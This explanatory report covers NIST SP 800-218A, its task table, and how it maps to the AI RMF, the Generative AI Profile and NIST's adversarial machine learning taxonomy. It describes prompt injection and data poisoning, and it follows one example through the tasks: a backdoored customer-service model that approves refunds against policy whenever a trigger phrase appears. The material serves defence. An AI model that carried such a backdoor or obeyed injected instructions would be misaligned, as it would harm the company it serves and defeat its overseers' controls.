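# How NIST SP 800-218A fits NIST's wider AI risk guidance

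## What SP 800-218A is and how it came to be written

NIST Special Publication 800-218A is a set of voluntary recommendations for developing generative AI securely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, published it on 26 July 2024. Most of it is one long table of practices that developers should follow or consider to stop anyone from stealing the model, poisoning its training data or inserting malicious code into it. It belongs to a group of five NIST documents on AI risk, all first released between January 2023 and July 2024. Newcomers easily confuse them because their subjects overlap.

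SP 800-218A extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), an older NIST document about software in general. NIST advises using the two together.

### The framework underneath

Most software development methods include little on security, so developers have to add it. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is NIST's list of security practices to add. According to the timeline in NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, NIST published the first version as a white paper in April 2020 and version 1.1 as Special Publication 800-218 in February 2022.

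The list has two levels. A practice is a goal, and its tasks are the actions that serve it. Practice PW.7, for example, is to check human-readable code for vulnerabilities. Task PW.7.1 is to decide whether people or tools should do the checking, and PW.7.2 is to do it and record what turns up. The practices fall into four groups:

- Prepare the Organization (PO) covers people, processes and tools, including training and secure development environments.
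- Protect Software (PS) is about guarding code against tampering and unauthorised access.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW), the largest group, runs from design through coding and testing to default settings.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) deals with the flaws that remain in released software.

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* why AI needs more than this. AI models blur the line between code and data, which conventional software keeps apart. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and users steer it in plain language, so a cleverly written prompt can serve as an attack. Training data may come from unvetted sources. Some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, so they could contain hidden code. Record-keeping is also harder.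 A developer can track every version of the source code, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and no one can fully trace everything that went into them. For this problem, Booth and colleagues advise developers to apply secure practices as far as they can and document what those practices do not cover.

SP 800-218A therefore keeps the SSDF's structure and adds to it. Its table has 48 tasks. Forty-two come from SSDF 1.1, three of them with altered wording, and six are new:

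- PO.5.3, monitoring development environments for suspicious activity
- PS.1.2, protecting training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data
- PS.1.3, protecting model weights and configuration parameters
- PW.3.1, analysing data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use
- PW.3.2, tracking where the data came from
- PW.3.3, including adversarial samples (inputs that imitate an attack) in training and testing data

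Five of the six new tasks concern data or weights, where an AI model differs most from an ordinary program. SP 800-218A adds nothing specific to AI for ten of the older tasks.

Each task also has a priority, which SSDF tasks lack. Twenty-one are high priority, 22 medium and five low. NIST intends organisations to use these priorities as a starting point for their own ranking, and to adapt the whole table rather than follow it as a checklist.

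### One row, read across

In the row for PS.1.3, for example, the first column gives the practice, PS.1, which is to protect all forms of code and data from unauthorised access and tampering. A tag marks the practice as modified because the SSDF 1.1 wording covered only code. The second column gives the task, which is to protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorised access and modification, with the tag "Not part of SSDF 1.1". The third column gives the priority, which is high.

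The fourth column is the one specific to AI. Entries in it can be recommendations (R), which an organisation should carry out, considerations (C), which it should think about carrying out, or notes (N), which only add information. PS.1.3 has four recommendations:

- R1 is to keep weights and configuration parameters separate from the training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data.
- R2 is to monitor their integrity continuously and, for closed models only, their confidentiality. A developer who has published the weights has no secret left to keep, but still needs to know if someone alters them.
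- R3 is least privilege, meaning that people and programs get only the access they need.
- R4 is to add further protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, or machines with no network connection.

The last column lists informative references, which point to related passages in other documents without making those passages requirements. PS.1.3 has only one, to the entry on model theft in the security non-profit OWASP's list of ten common vulnerabilities in language-model applications. References elsewhere in the table also point to two of NIST's own AI documents.

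Under task PS.1.1, allowing only indirect access to model weights is a recommendation (R), while preventing all human access to them is a consideration (C). A company that lets some engineers work with the weights through a controlled interface would satisfy the recommendation and could reasonably decide against preventing all human access.

R4 names types of protection but doesn't specify how strong they should be or what class of attacker they should withstand. SP 800-218A refers readers to the SSDF's implementation examples for how to carry out the tasks, but the six new tasks, which are the most specific to AI, are not in SSDF 1.1 and so have no examples there. NIST was considering adding a column of examples to a future version of the profile.

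### Who it is for and where it stops

Booth and colleagues wrote SP 800-218A for three audiences. AI model producers develop their own generative AI or dual-use foundation models. AI system producers build software on such a model. AI system acquirers buy the resulting products or services. For example, one company might train a model, a second might host an application that runs on it, and a third might buy access. The third company can use the publication's table to write an agreement that specifies which company is responsible for each task and how each will attest that it has done its part.

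The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from a presidential order. It means a model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), has at least tens of billions of parameters and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that try to stop users from reaching these abilities.

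SP 800-218A covers the development of AI models, which includes finding data; designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model; and building it into other software. It excludes deployment, operation and most data governance, but includes the cybersecurity of the data that goes into the model. It treats source code the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, on the assumption that developers should check all of it before use.

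The boundary between development and operation is not strict. Under RV.1.1, producers should log, monitor and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs, and under RV.2.2 they should have criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. Both are hard to do without observing the model in use. This suggests that a developer's duty to find and fix flaws continues after release, while other guidance covers the daily running of an AI service.

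### The order behind it and the release of July 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a) gave NIST 270 days to complete several tasks. One was to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which became SP 800-218A. Two others were to write a companion to NIST's general AI risk framework and to write guidance on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models.

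NIST held a workshop on 17 January 2024 to gather suggestions for the profile (NIST, 2025). Booth and colleagues published a draft on 29 April and took comments until 2 June. The final version came out on 26 July, 270 days after Executive Order 14110 was issued. On the same day, the Commerce Department released the generative AI companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a first draft of guidance on the misuse of models, a plan for international work on AI standards, and Dioptra, a software testbed for measuring how attacks affect machine learning models.

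Four other NIST documents help show where SP 800-218A fits. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary method for managing all kinds of AI risk, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Generative AI Profile applies that framework to twelve risks of generative AI. The attack taxonomy names and classifies attacks on machine learning systems and ways to mitigate them. The misuse draft, from the AI Safety Institute then housed at NIST, covers people who deliberately use a model to cause harm.

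| Number | First issued | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | July 2024 | Final | Secure development of generative AI and dual-use foundation models |
| AI 100-1 (AI RMF) | January 2023 | Final | Managing AI risks in general |
| AI 600-1 (Generative AI Profile) | July 2024 | Final | Twelve risks of generative AI |
| AI 100-2 (attack taxonomy) | January 2024 | Final, revised March 2025; draft of a new edition November 2026 | Attacks on machine learning and their mitigations |
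| AI 800-1 (misuse draft) | July 2024 | Draft, second version January 2025 | Deliberate misuse of models |

Some of these began before the order. NIST had published the AI RMF nine months earlier, and a draft of the attack taxonomy was already circulating.

Some of the documents now have unfamiliar names. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The new draft of the attack taxonomy, which NIST (2026) opened for comment until 18 December, accordingly covers "SI systems" and is numbered SP 2400-102.

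### Two kinds of profile

Two of the documents released on 26 July 2024 are "profiles" for generative AI, but of different kinds. SP 800-218A is an SSDF Community Profile, which enhances the SSDF's practices and tasks for one use. It is organized around development tasks such as PS.1.3. The other is an AI RMF profile, which applies the risk framework's outcomes to a particular setting, technology or sector. It lists actions for managing risk, many of which have nothing to do with writing software or with security.

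The Generative AI Profile is a profile of the AI RMF. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page revised in September 2026, lists a concept note for another planned AI RMF profile, on critical infrastructure. A supplier that claims to follow "the NIST profile for generative AI" could mean either the Generative AI Profile or SP 800-218A, so a buyer should ask for the publication number.

### Murugiah Souppaya and the other authors

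SP 800-218A has six authors. The first two listed, Harold Booth and Murugiah Souppaya, were from NIST's Computer Security Division. Apostol Vassilev and Michael Ogata also worked at NIST, Martin Stanley at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Karen Scarfone at a private consultancy. No part of the text is credited to an individual, so nothing in it counts as Souppaya's personal view.

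Souppaya worked on the underlying framework before the AI profile. The reference list of SP 800-218A names Souppaya as first author of SSDF 1.1, although NIST's web record for *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* gives the order as Scarfone, Souppaya and Dodson (2022). The draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) lists Souppaya as a former NIST employee who contributed before leaving. It credits its changes to Booth, Ogata and Karen Kent. Kent has the same ORCID, a researcher's permanent identifier, as Karen Scarfone, so all three also wrote the AI profile.

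### Where it stands now

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. The revocation ended the instruction to write SP 800-218A but did not withdraw the publication, which NIST had also issued under a 2014 statute on federal information security that a president cannot revoke. NIST's project page, last updated on 13 April 2026, still presents the profile as final. The January 2025 version of the page tied the profile to the order, but the 2026 version no longer mentions the order. The profile still uses the revoked order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which its glossary reproduces in full.

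The more practical uncertainty is that the SSDF is being revised. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 under Executive Order 14306, a later order on cybersecurity. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, according to its *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025). The draft adds two practices, PO.6 on improvement over time and PS.4 on robust and reliable updates. In April 2026, NIST's project page still listed version 1.1 as final.

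SP 800-218A follows version 1.1 row by row and contains no plan for keeping up with a new version. The introduction to the version 1.2 draft and its note to reviewers do not mention SP 800-218A. SP 800-218A reworded task PO.1.3 to cover third-party components "for use" in an organisation's software rather than "for reuse", but the 1.2 draft keeps "reuse", which is a small sign that the two texts are being developed separately. If version 1.2 becomes final in this form, AI developers who adopt it will have to match the two tables themselves and will have no AI-specific advice under PO.6 or PS.4. The nearest advice on model updates in SP 800-218A is to sign changes to a model digitally (PS.2.1) and to test it again after retraining (PW.8.2).

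## Security as one part of AI risk management

### The AI RMF and its seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the broadest of the five documents. It applies to any AI system in any sector, from design through use, and covers every kind of harm, including harm to society and the environment. Congress required the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so it never depended on Executive Order 14110.

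Its method has four functions. Take a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans:

- Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. The bank decides who may approve the chatbot and who may shut it down.
- Map sets out the system's purpose, its users and what could go wrong. Staff might note that some customers will write in poor English and that the chatbot can read account data.
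- Measure assesses those risks. The bank tests how often the answers are wrong, whether some groups of customers get worse ones, and whether an outsider can extract account data.
- Manage is the response. For each risk the bank can reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it.

Govern applies at every stage, while an organisation can apply the other three functions to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. NIST divides each function into categories and then into numbered subcategories, such as Measure 2.7, which describe outcomes.

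Only one of the bank's three tests is about security. The AI RMF lists security and resilience as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The other six are validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The Measure function has a subcategory for each, from 2.5 for validity and reliability to 2.11 for fairness and bias, with security and resilience under 2.7.

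SP 800-218A deals with that one characteristic. In its second section, Booth and colleagues state as a limitation that the SSDF and the profile "only address cybersecurity risk management". They give data privacy, intellectual property and bias as examples of other risks, which an organisation should manage alongside security in a single programme. A developer could complete every task in the table, keep its weights safe and its data free of tampering, and still release a model that invents facts or treats some users unfairly.

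For the other risks, SP 800-218A refers readers to further NIST publications, including the AI RMF and its Playbook, the Generative AI Profile, the NIST Privacy Framework and a guide to bias in AI. The list is a little untidy because it also includes two security publications, the attack taxonomy and a guide to supply chain cybersecurity.

NIST still divides the field in much this way. Its *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on technology risk across an enterprise. The draft treats cybersecurity, privacy, supply chain and AI (now called "super intelligence") as separate disciplines for managers to bring together.

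### What the mapping connects

The last column of SP 800-218A's table links many of its tasks to AI RMF subcategories. NIST gives no totals, so the figures below come from counting the rows.

| Group of tasks | Tasks | With an AI RMF reference | Pointing to Measure 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Protect Software (PS) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 19 | 10 | 5 |
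| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 48 | 31 | 14 |

Under Measure 2.7, organizations should evaluate and document "AI system security and resilience", starting from the risks identified in the Map function. The table's references reflect the stated limitation. Of the seven subcategories that match the characteristics of trustworthy AI, the table cites 2.7 in fourteen rows, 2.5 (validity and reliability) in one, and those on safety, transparency, explanation, privacy and fairness in none. Most of the other references are to general management outcomes, such as training staff (Govern 2.2) or planning how to monitor a system after release (Manage 4.1).

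Like any informative reference, an entry here only points to useful material. A company can complete a task without achieving the outcome in the cited passage, or achieve the outcome without completing the task. For example, task PW.9.1 is to define secure default settings, and its only reference is to Measure 2.7. A company that chooses good defaults makes its product safer, but it has not yet evaluated the product's security. A high number of references also does not show that a topic is well covered. Seven of the fourteen references to Measure 2.7 come from the RV group, where several neighbouring tasks have nearly the same list of references.

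A missing reference is weak evidence too. None of the six Protect Software (PS) tasks has a reference to the AI RMF, although protecting training data (PS.1.2) and model weights (PS.1.3) are plainly matters of security and resilience. SP 800-218A does not explain the gap. It may be because the PS tasks provide security while Measure 2.7 concerns evaluating it, but that would not explain why PW.9.1, which also provides security, has the reference.

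The gap matters to anyone who uses the AI RMF as an index. A company that organises its work by AI RMF subcategory might search the table for Measure 2.7 to see what secure development adds. It would find fourteen tasks on checks, reviews, testing, default settings and vulnerabilities, but miss every task on guarding the weights. Such a company should read all 48 rows, because seventeen have no AI RMF reference. Of those seventeen, eleven refer only to OWASP's list or the attack taxonomy, and six have no references at all.

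### Twelve risks of generative AI

The full title of the Generative AI Profile is easy to mistake for that of the parent framework: NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities, meaning easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
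- confabulation, or false content stated with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts, chiefly from the computing power that models need
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too heavily on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it
- information integrity, which covers misinformation and deliberate disinformation
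- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

After describing the risks, NIST suggests actions for managing them. Each action belongs to an AI RMF subcategory and is tagged with the risks it addresses. For example, MS-2.7-001 is the first action under Measure 2.7.

Two of the twelve risks overlap most with SP 800-218A. The first, Information Security, includes the risk that generative AI helps attackers find weaknesses in other people's systems, write malware or compose phishing messages. It also includes attacks on the AI system itself. An attacker may poison the system's training data or use prompt injection, which means supplying text that makes the system behave in ways its developer did not intend. The attacker can also supply this text indirectly, by planting instructions in a web page or document that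 an application built on a language model later retrieves. NIST notes that security researchers have used this route to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on a remote machine. The system's availability needs protecting, as do the integrity of its code, training data and weights, and the confidentiality of any of these that are meant to be secret.

SP 800-218A addresses threats to an AI model or the system around it. It recommends that a risk model include threats such as poisoned data, stolen weights and prompts that put a service out of action. A model that writes effective malware for a customer may have no vulnerability of this kind.

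Value Chain and Component Integration covers parts that come from someone else, such as bought datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries. Relying on outside parts is a risk in conventional software too, but NIST gives three reasons why generative AI makes it worse. Training datasets may be too large for people to vet. Foundation models are hard to train, so many developers build on the same few. And companies may build generative AI into many other products and services. When a system with many outside parts goes wrong, it can be difficult to tell which part caused the problem.

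The risk can arise without an attacker. NIST gives the example of widely used test datasets that contain mislabelled items, which distort the results developers use to choose a model. The risk therefore includes poor quality and lack of accountability as well as sabotage, and SP 800-218A covers only part of it.

### Matching actions with tasks

The profile lists nine suggested actions under Measure 2.7, but they cover security unevenly. Four deal wholly or partly with content provenance, meaning the origin and history of a piece of content. One of those four is to survey users on how satisfied they are with AI-generated content and whether they think it is authentic. The coverage is uneven because the actions mainly reflect the themes NIST's public working group concentrated on, which were governance, content provenance, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents.

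SP 800-218A and the profile don't map their entries to each other, but similar wording makes some matches clear. Readers can sometimes find matches through the AI RMF, because the profile groups its actions by AI RMF subcategory and SP 800-218A refers to the same subcategories.

| Generative AI Profile action | SP 800-218A task | AI RMF subcategory linking them |
|---|---|---|
| MG-2.4-004: set and regularly review criteria for deactivating a system | RV.2.2: plan responses to vulnerabilities, with criteria for when to stop using a model | Manage 2.4 |
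| MG-3.1-002: test for value chain risks | PW.4.4: verify that third-party components meet requirements | None |
| MS-2.7-001: assess threats, including theft or exposure of weights | PS.1.3: protect weights and configuration parameters | None |

In the first pair, a security team can follow the reference from RV.2.2 to Manage 2.4, which is about being able to switch off or override a system that performs badly. The team can then look up Manage 2.4 in the profile and find MG-2.4-004. The two pieces of advice are similar enough that one set of shutdown criteria can serve both, provided it also covers failures unrelated to security.

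In the second pair, PW.4.4 has more technical detail, while MG-3.1-002 covers more kinds of risk. Under PW.4.4, developers should check the integrity, provenance and security of acquired models, datasets, reward models (which score another model's outputs during training) and adaptation layers, then scan and test acquired models for malicious content. MG-3.1-002 covers poisoned data and malware, as well as a supplier's labour practices, compliance with rules on where data may be kept, and geopolitical alignment. A dataset could pass the checks under PW.4.4 even though the supplier had mistreated the people who labelled it.

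The third pair is MS-2.7-001, which covers assessment, and PS.1.3, which covers protection. Under MS-2.7-001, organizations "apply established security measures" to judge how likely and how serious various threats are, but NIST does not list the measures there. PS.1.3 names several that would protect the weights. The two items complement each other, but the official references do not connect them.

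Direct citations are just as sparse. The final Generative AI Profile cites neither the SSDF nor SP 800-218A. Its closest reference is the phrase "secure software development practices", one entry in a long list of governance tools in an appendix. SP 800-218A names the profile only in its list of further resources, and links to the initial public draft rather than the final text. This is partly because NIST's Editorial Review Board approved both documents on 25 July 2024, the day before their release, so neither could cite a published final version of the other. However, a draft of SP 800-218A had been public since April, and the profile could have cited that.

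NIST's catalogue lists eight authors for the Generative AI Profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), including Martin Stanley, who is also an author of SP 800-218A. Stanley and Harold Booth helped lead the working group behind the profile. This overlap makes it likely that each team knew what the other was doing, but it does not show readers how the table in one document relates to the table in the other.

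### When bias is a security matter

SP 800-218A names bias as one of the risks it does not address. Yet its task PW.3.1 has developers analyse data for signs of "data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering" before using it, and bias detection is among the suggested methods. The parent practice, PW.3, is meant to keep out data that is likely to harm the model's cybersecurity, so PW.3.1 can be read as covering bias only as far as it affects security.

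Three invented cases show where the line falls:

- An attacker adds thousands of examples to the training data of a spam filter, all labelling messages from one domain as harmless. The resulting bias is the trace of an attack, so this is a security matter.
- A company trains a malware detector almost entirely on programs written for one operating system. Nobody has interfered with the data, but the detector misses malware written for other systems, and an attacker who learns this can exploit it. This is a security matter as well, though it began as a mistake.
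- A company trains a hiring assistant on its own past decisions, which favoured men. The assistant ranks women lower. No one outside gains access or control, and the system is no easier to attack than before. This is discrimination, and it belongs under Measure 2.11.

A workable test for whether SP 800-218A applies is whether the skew in the data is a sign of tampering or gives an attacker something to exploit. If neither is true, the problem may still be serious, but SP 800-218A is the wrong document for deciding what to do about it. The references for PW.3.1 fit this reading because they do not include Measure 2.11.

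The Generative AI Profile covers the third case in much more detail. Action MS-2.11-004 includes examining how well the data represents different demographic groups and whether a feature such as dialect stands in for group membership. In MS-2.11-005, homogeneity has a meaning unrelated to attack. A model trained too heavily on the output of other models can stop producing less common material, an effect known as model collapse.

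NIST sometimes assigns an action in the profile to more than one risk category. It tags MG-2.2-004, which is to check content and data for representational bias and reduce it, with both Harmful Bias and Information Security. One scan of the data may well serve both purposes, but judging the results for bias is different from judging them for security. A developer's report of having completed PW.3.1 therefore does not show that the model treats people fairly. A buyer who cares about fairness should ask for results from the tests described in MS-2.11-002, which examine the model's outputs for different groups.

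### Changes to the AI RMF and a new security profile

NIST is revising the AI RMF. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) included the instruction in a March presentation on its work under the plan, and in August 2026 it still described the new version as in progress on its page for the framework. Version 1.0 is the text to use until the new version appears.

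The ordered deletions should have little direct effect on SP 800-218A. None of its tasks refers to Measure 2.11 on bias, Measure 2.12 on environmental impact or Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity. Renumbering the subcategories would do more damage, because the 31 rows with AI RMF references identify them by their 2023 numbers. The Generative AI Profile is more exposed to the deletions, because three of its twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) overlap with subjects NIST has to remove, and its tables reproduce the wording of the framework's subcategories. The instruction, as NIST reports it, names only the framework, so the profile could for a time describe risks that the framework no longer mentions.

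NIST is also developing separate security guidance for AI, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), NIST's voluntary guidance on managing cybersecurity risk across an organisation, and sets priorities within it for organisations that use AI or face attackers who do. Megas and colleagues explain that the AI RMF already directs readers to the CSF, and to NIST's older Risk Management Framework, for security risks.

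The Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas. Secure is about protecting AI components when an organisation builds them into its own systems. Defend is about using AI for cyber defence. Thwart is about withstanding attacks that AI makes possible, which is the half of the Information Security risk that SP 800-218A leaves out. Secure is the closest to SP 800-218A, but it takes the perspective of the organisation that runs the system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool could use SP 800-218A to decide what to require of the developer, and the Cyber AI Profile to plan how its own staff will protect the tool once it is on the hospital's network.

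Megas and colleagues do not intend the Cyber AI Profile to replace existing frameworks, so it does not replace SP 800-218A. Their draft gives only examples of informative references, and they asked commenters to suggest more. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026, with more resources mapped to the CSF. That mapping is an obvious place to connect SP 800-218A's development tasks with running an AI system securely.

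NIST is writing more specific instructions for securing AI systems as overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use. Stanley, who now works at NIST, presented the overlays in January 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*. The overlays build on controls that federal agencies already use, so agencies may find them easier to adopt than a new set of practices.

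## From a list of attacks to development practices

SP 800-218A recommends practices for developers, while the attack taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data. Apostol Vassilev of NIST is the taxonomy's first author and the third author of SP 800-218A, but little in the text of either document links the two.

### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

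Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition, first separate predictive AI, which sorts things into classes or forecasts values, from generative AI. They then classify attacks in four ways:

- Stage of learning. The attack takes place while the developer is training the model or after its deployment.
- Goal. The attacker may want to stop the system from working (availability), make it give wrong results (integrity) or extract restricted information (privacy). Generative AI adds a further goal, getting around a model's safeguards in order to misuse it.
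- Capabilities. The attacker might control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives. Some attackers can only send queries, as any customer could.
- Knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing. White-box attacks are less realistic, but researchers use them to test a system against the worst case.

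In one well-known case, a vision system read altered stop signs as speed limit signs. This attack takes place after deployment and violates integrity. The attacker needs to control what the camera sees, but not the training data.

These are the main classes of attack:

- Evasion means changing an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, often in a way that people would not notice.
- Poisoning means interfering with training, either through the data or through the model's parameters.
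- Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, for example, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Supply chain attacks reach a system through something its developer obtained from others, such as a dataset or a pre-trained model.
- Prompt injection is direct when the person using the system writes the hostile text, and indirect when someone else plants it in material that the system reads.

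Vassilev and colleagues leave out conventional attacks on the platforms that AI runs on, failures that involve no attacker, and any recommendation on how much risk is acceptable. Their taxonomy does not cover an intruder who copies a training set using a stolen password, for example, but SP 800-218A covers that case under PS.1.2.

### Where SP 800-218A cites it

Task PW.1.1 is to model the security risks to the software. Its first recommendation cites the taxonomy for the kinds of threat to include and gives seven examples: poisoned data, stolen weights, prompts that disable a service, malicious or unwanted content in inputs and outputs, supply chain attacks, unauthorised disclosure and misconfigured data pipelines. The list is not a summary of the taxonomy, because it includes misconfigured pipelines, which are usually mistakes rather than attacks, and does not name evasion, one of the main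 classes of attack. A developer who copies only these seven examples into a risk model could therefore miss evasion.

Four other tasks list the taxonomy as an informative reference:

- PW.3.2, tracking where data came from
- PW.3.3, including adversarial samples in training and testing data
- PW.4.4, verifying third-party components
- RV.2.1, analysing vulnerabilities

The entry in each row is just "Adv ML", with no section number or type of attack, so a developer working on PW.4.4 has to search a document of more than 100 pages for the part on supply chains. References to OWASP's list are more precise and often point to a single preventive measure.

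The choice of rows that cite the taxonomy is also odd. PW.3.1, the task of analysing data for signs of poisoning, does not cite it, although poisoning is one of the taxonomy's main subjects. PW.5.1, which covers the handling of prompts, does not cite it either. Searching the table for "Adv ML" is therefore a poor way to find the tasks that help against a given attack.

### A poisoned dataset, followed through the tasks

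Suppose a company buys a set of example conversations to fine-tune a customer service model, but someone tampered with the set before the sale. The fine-tuned model behaves normally until a customer's message contains a certain phrase, and then it approves a refund regardless of company policy.

In the taxonomy, this is backdoor poisoning, a type of data poisoning in which a hidden trigger sets off the bad behaviour. It happens during training and violates integrity. The attacker needs control of some training data and, later, a way to get the trigger into an input, which here means writing to customer service. Because the data came from a supplier, it is also a supply chain attack.

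The first chance to stop the attack comes before training. Under PW.4.4, the company should verify the integrity, provenance and security of any dataset it acquires, and under PW.3.2 it should record where the data came from and which parts have no known origin. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, can show that the file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier's copy was clean.

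Next, under PW.3.1, the company analyses the data itself. The suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering and having a person review the examples. These work best when the tampered examples stand out. Vassilev and colleagues describe clean-label attacks on predictive models, in which the attacker does not control the labels on the poisoned examples. A reviewer who looks only for wrong labels could approve such a dataset.

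After fine-tuning, the company should scan the model for backdoors (PW.7.2) and test it (PW.8.2). Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a developer retrains a model or adds a data source, so the company should test again after adding the new dataset. But a backdoored model can do well on ordinary tests, and testers may find the backdoor only if they happen to try the trigger phrase or something close to it.

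Suppose they miss it, and the finance team notices the refunds a month later. Under RV.2.1 the company analyses the vulnerability, which may include studying the model's inputs and outputs closely. If it has kept its logs, it may find that the phrase appears in every suspicious conversation. Under RV.3.1 it looks for the root cause, and according to a note there, being able to review the training data afterwards can help. But storing that data for future reference is only a consideration under PS.1.2, so a company could follow every recommendation and still have no training data to review.

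Under RV.2.2, the company applies its criteria for stopping or rolling back a model, and it should allow for the time and cost of rebuilding. It can roll back only if it kept a version from before the bad dataset. SP 800-218A gives high priority to RV.2.2 but low priority to PS.3.1, the task of archiving each release. A company that plans to rely on rollback should give PS.3.1 a higher priority. The company should also check any other model it trained on the same conversations, as RV.3.3 suggests for similar vulnerabilities in general.

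### Why a completed task is not proof of safety

The company in this example could have completed every task before release and still shipped the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues explain why by comparing AI with cryptography. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to prove limits on how well common mitigations can work. Many mitigations are therefore "empirical and limited in nature". Developers adopt them because they seem to work, but a new attack technique may defeat them.

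A record that a developer completed PW.3.1 is evidence of effort and probably of lower risk, but it does not show that the developer's checks would stop a poisoned dataset. A buyer who wants that evidence should ask which attacks the developer tried, how much the testers knew about the defences, and what happened. Tests are more informative when the testers know the defences, because a real attacker may learn about them too. Even good results cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

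In June, NIST (2026) added a theoretical argument by announcing a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that some formal systems contain true statements they cannot prove. NIST presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. That favours the parts of SP 800-218A that a developer has to keep repeating, such as frequent scanning and periodic audits under RV.1.2, over checks made once before release.

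### The edition that SP 800-218A cites

SP 800-218A cites the first final edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which NIST numbered as the 2023 edition but published in January 2024. The March 2025 edition replaced it. According to Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems*, the revisions included an updated and restructured section on generative AI. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute also joined the author list.

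The taxonomy's added index gives each type of attack a number, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. It is one of the two additions that matter most for anyone using the taxonomy with SP 800-218A, because a future version of the profile could use those numbers to refer to attacks precisely.

The other is a section on the security of agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as browsing the web or running commands. SP 800-218A has no task specifically for them. It applies least privilege to the people, tools and pipelines that handle a model, but no task covers limiting what the finished model may do. The closest advice is a consideration under PW.1.1, to check that a model does not make significant security decisions without a person involved. Five rows also refer to OWASP's entry on "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more power to act than it needs.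 Developers of agents can find useful advice by following those references, but would have to turn it into tasks themselves.

A smaller gap concerns quantized models, which developers have compressed by storing the weights less precisely. Vassilev and colleagues discuss them among the field's open challenges. PW.8.2 calls for retesting when developers retrain a model or add new data sources, but not when they compress it. Developers should retest after compression too, because customers will use the compressed model.

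SP 800-218A cites the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, but the taxonomy's executive summary and introduction do not mention SP 800-218A, although it had been out for eight months. In those sections, Vassilev and colleagues take their concepts of security and resilience from the AI RMF and hope to inform "future practice guides".

NIST itself was slow to switch editions. In August 2025, slides for its *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025) still listed the 2023 edition. The draft edition of November 2026 will widen the gap on agents if it becomes final, because NIST describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems and has given those attacks their own index. The "Adv ML" entries are vague, but they contain no section numbers, so a new edition cannot break them.

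### Prompt injection and the limits of development

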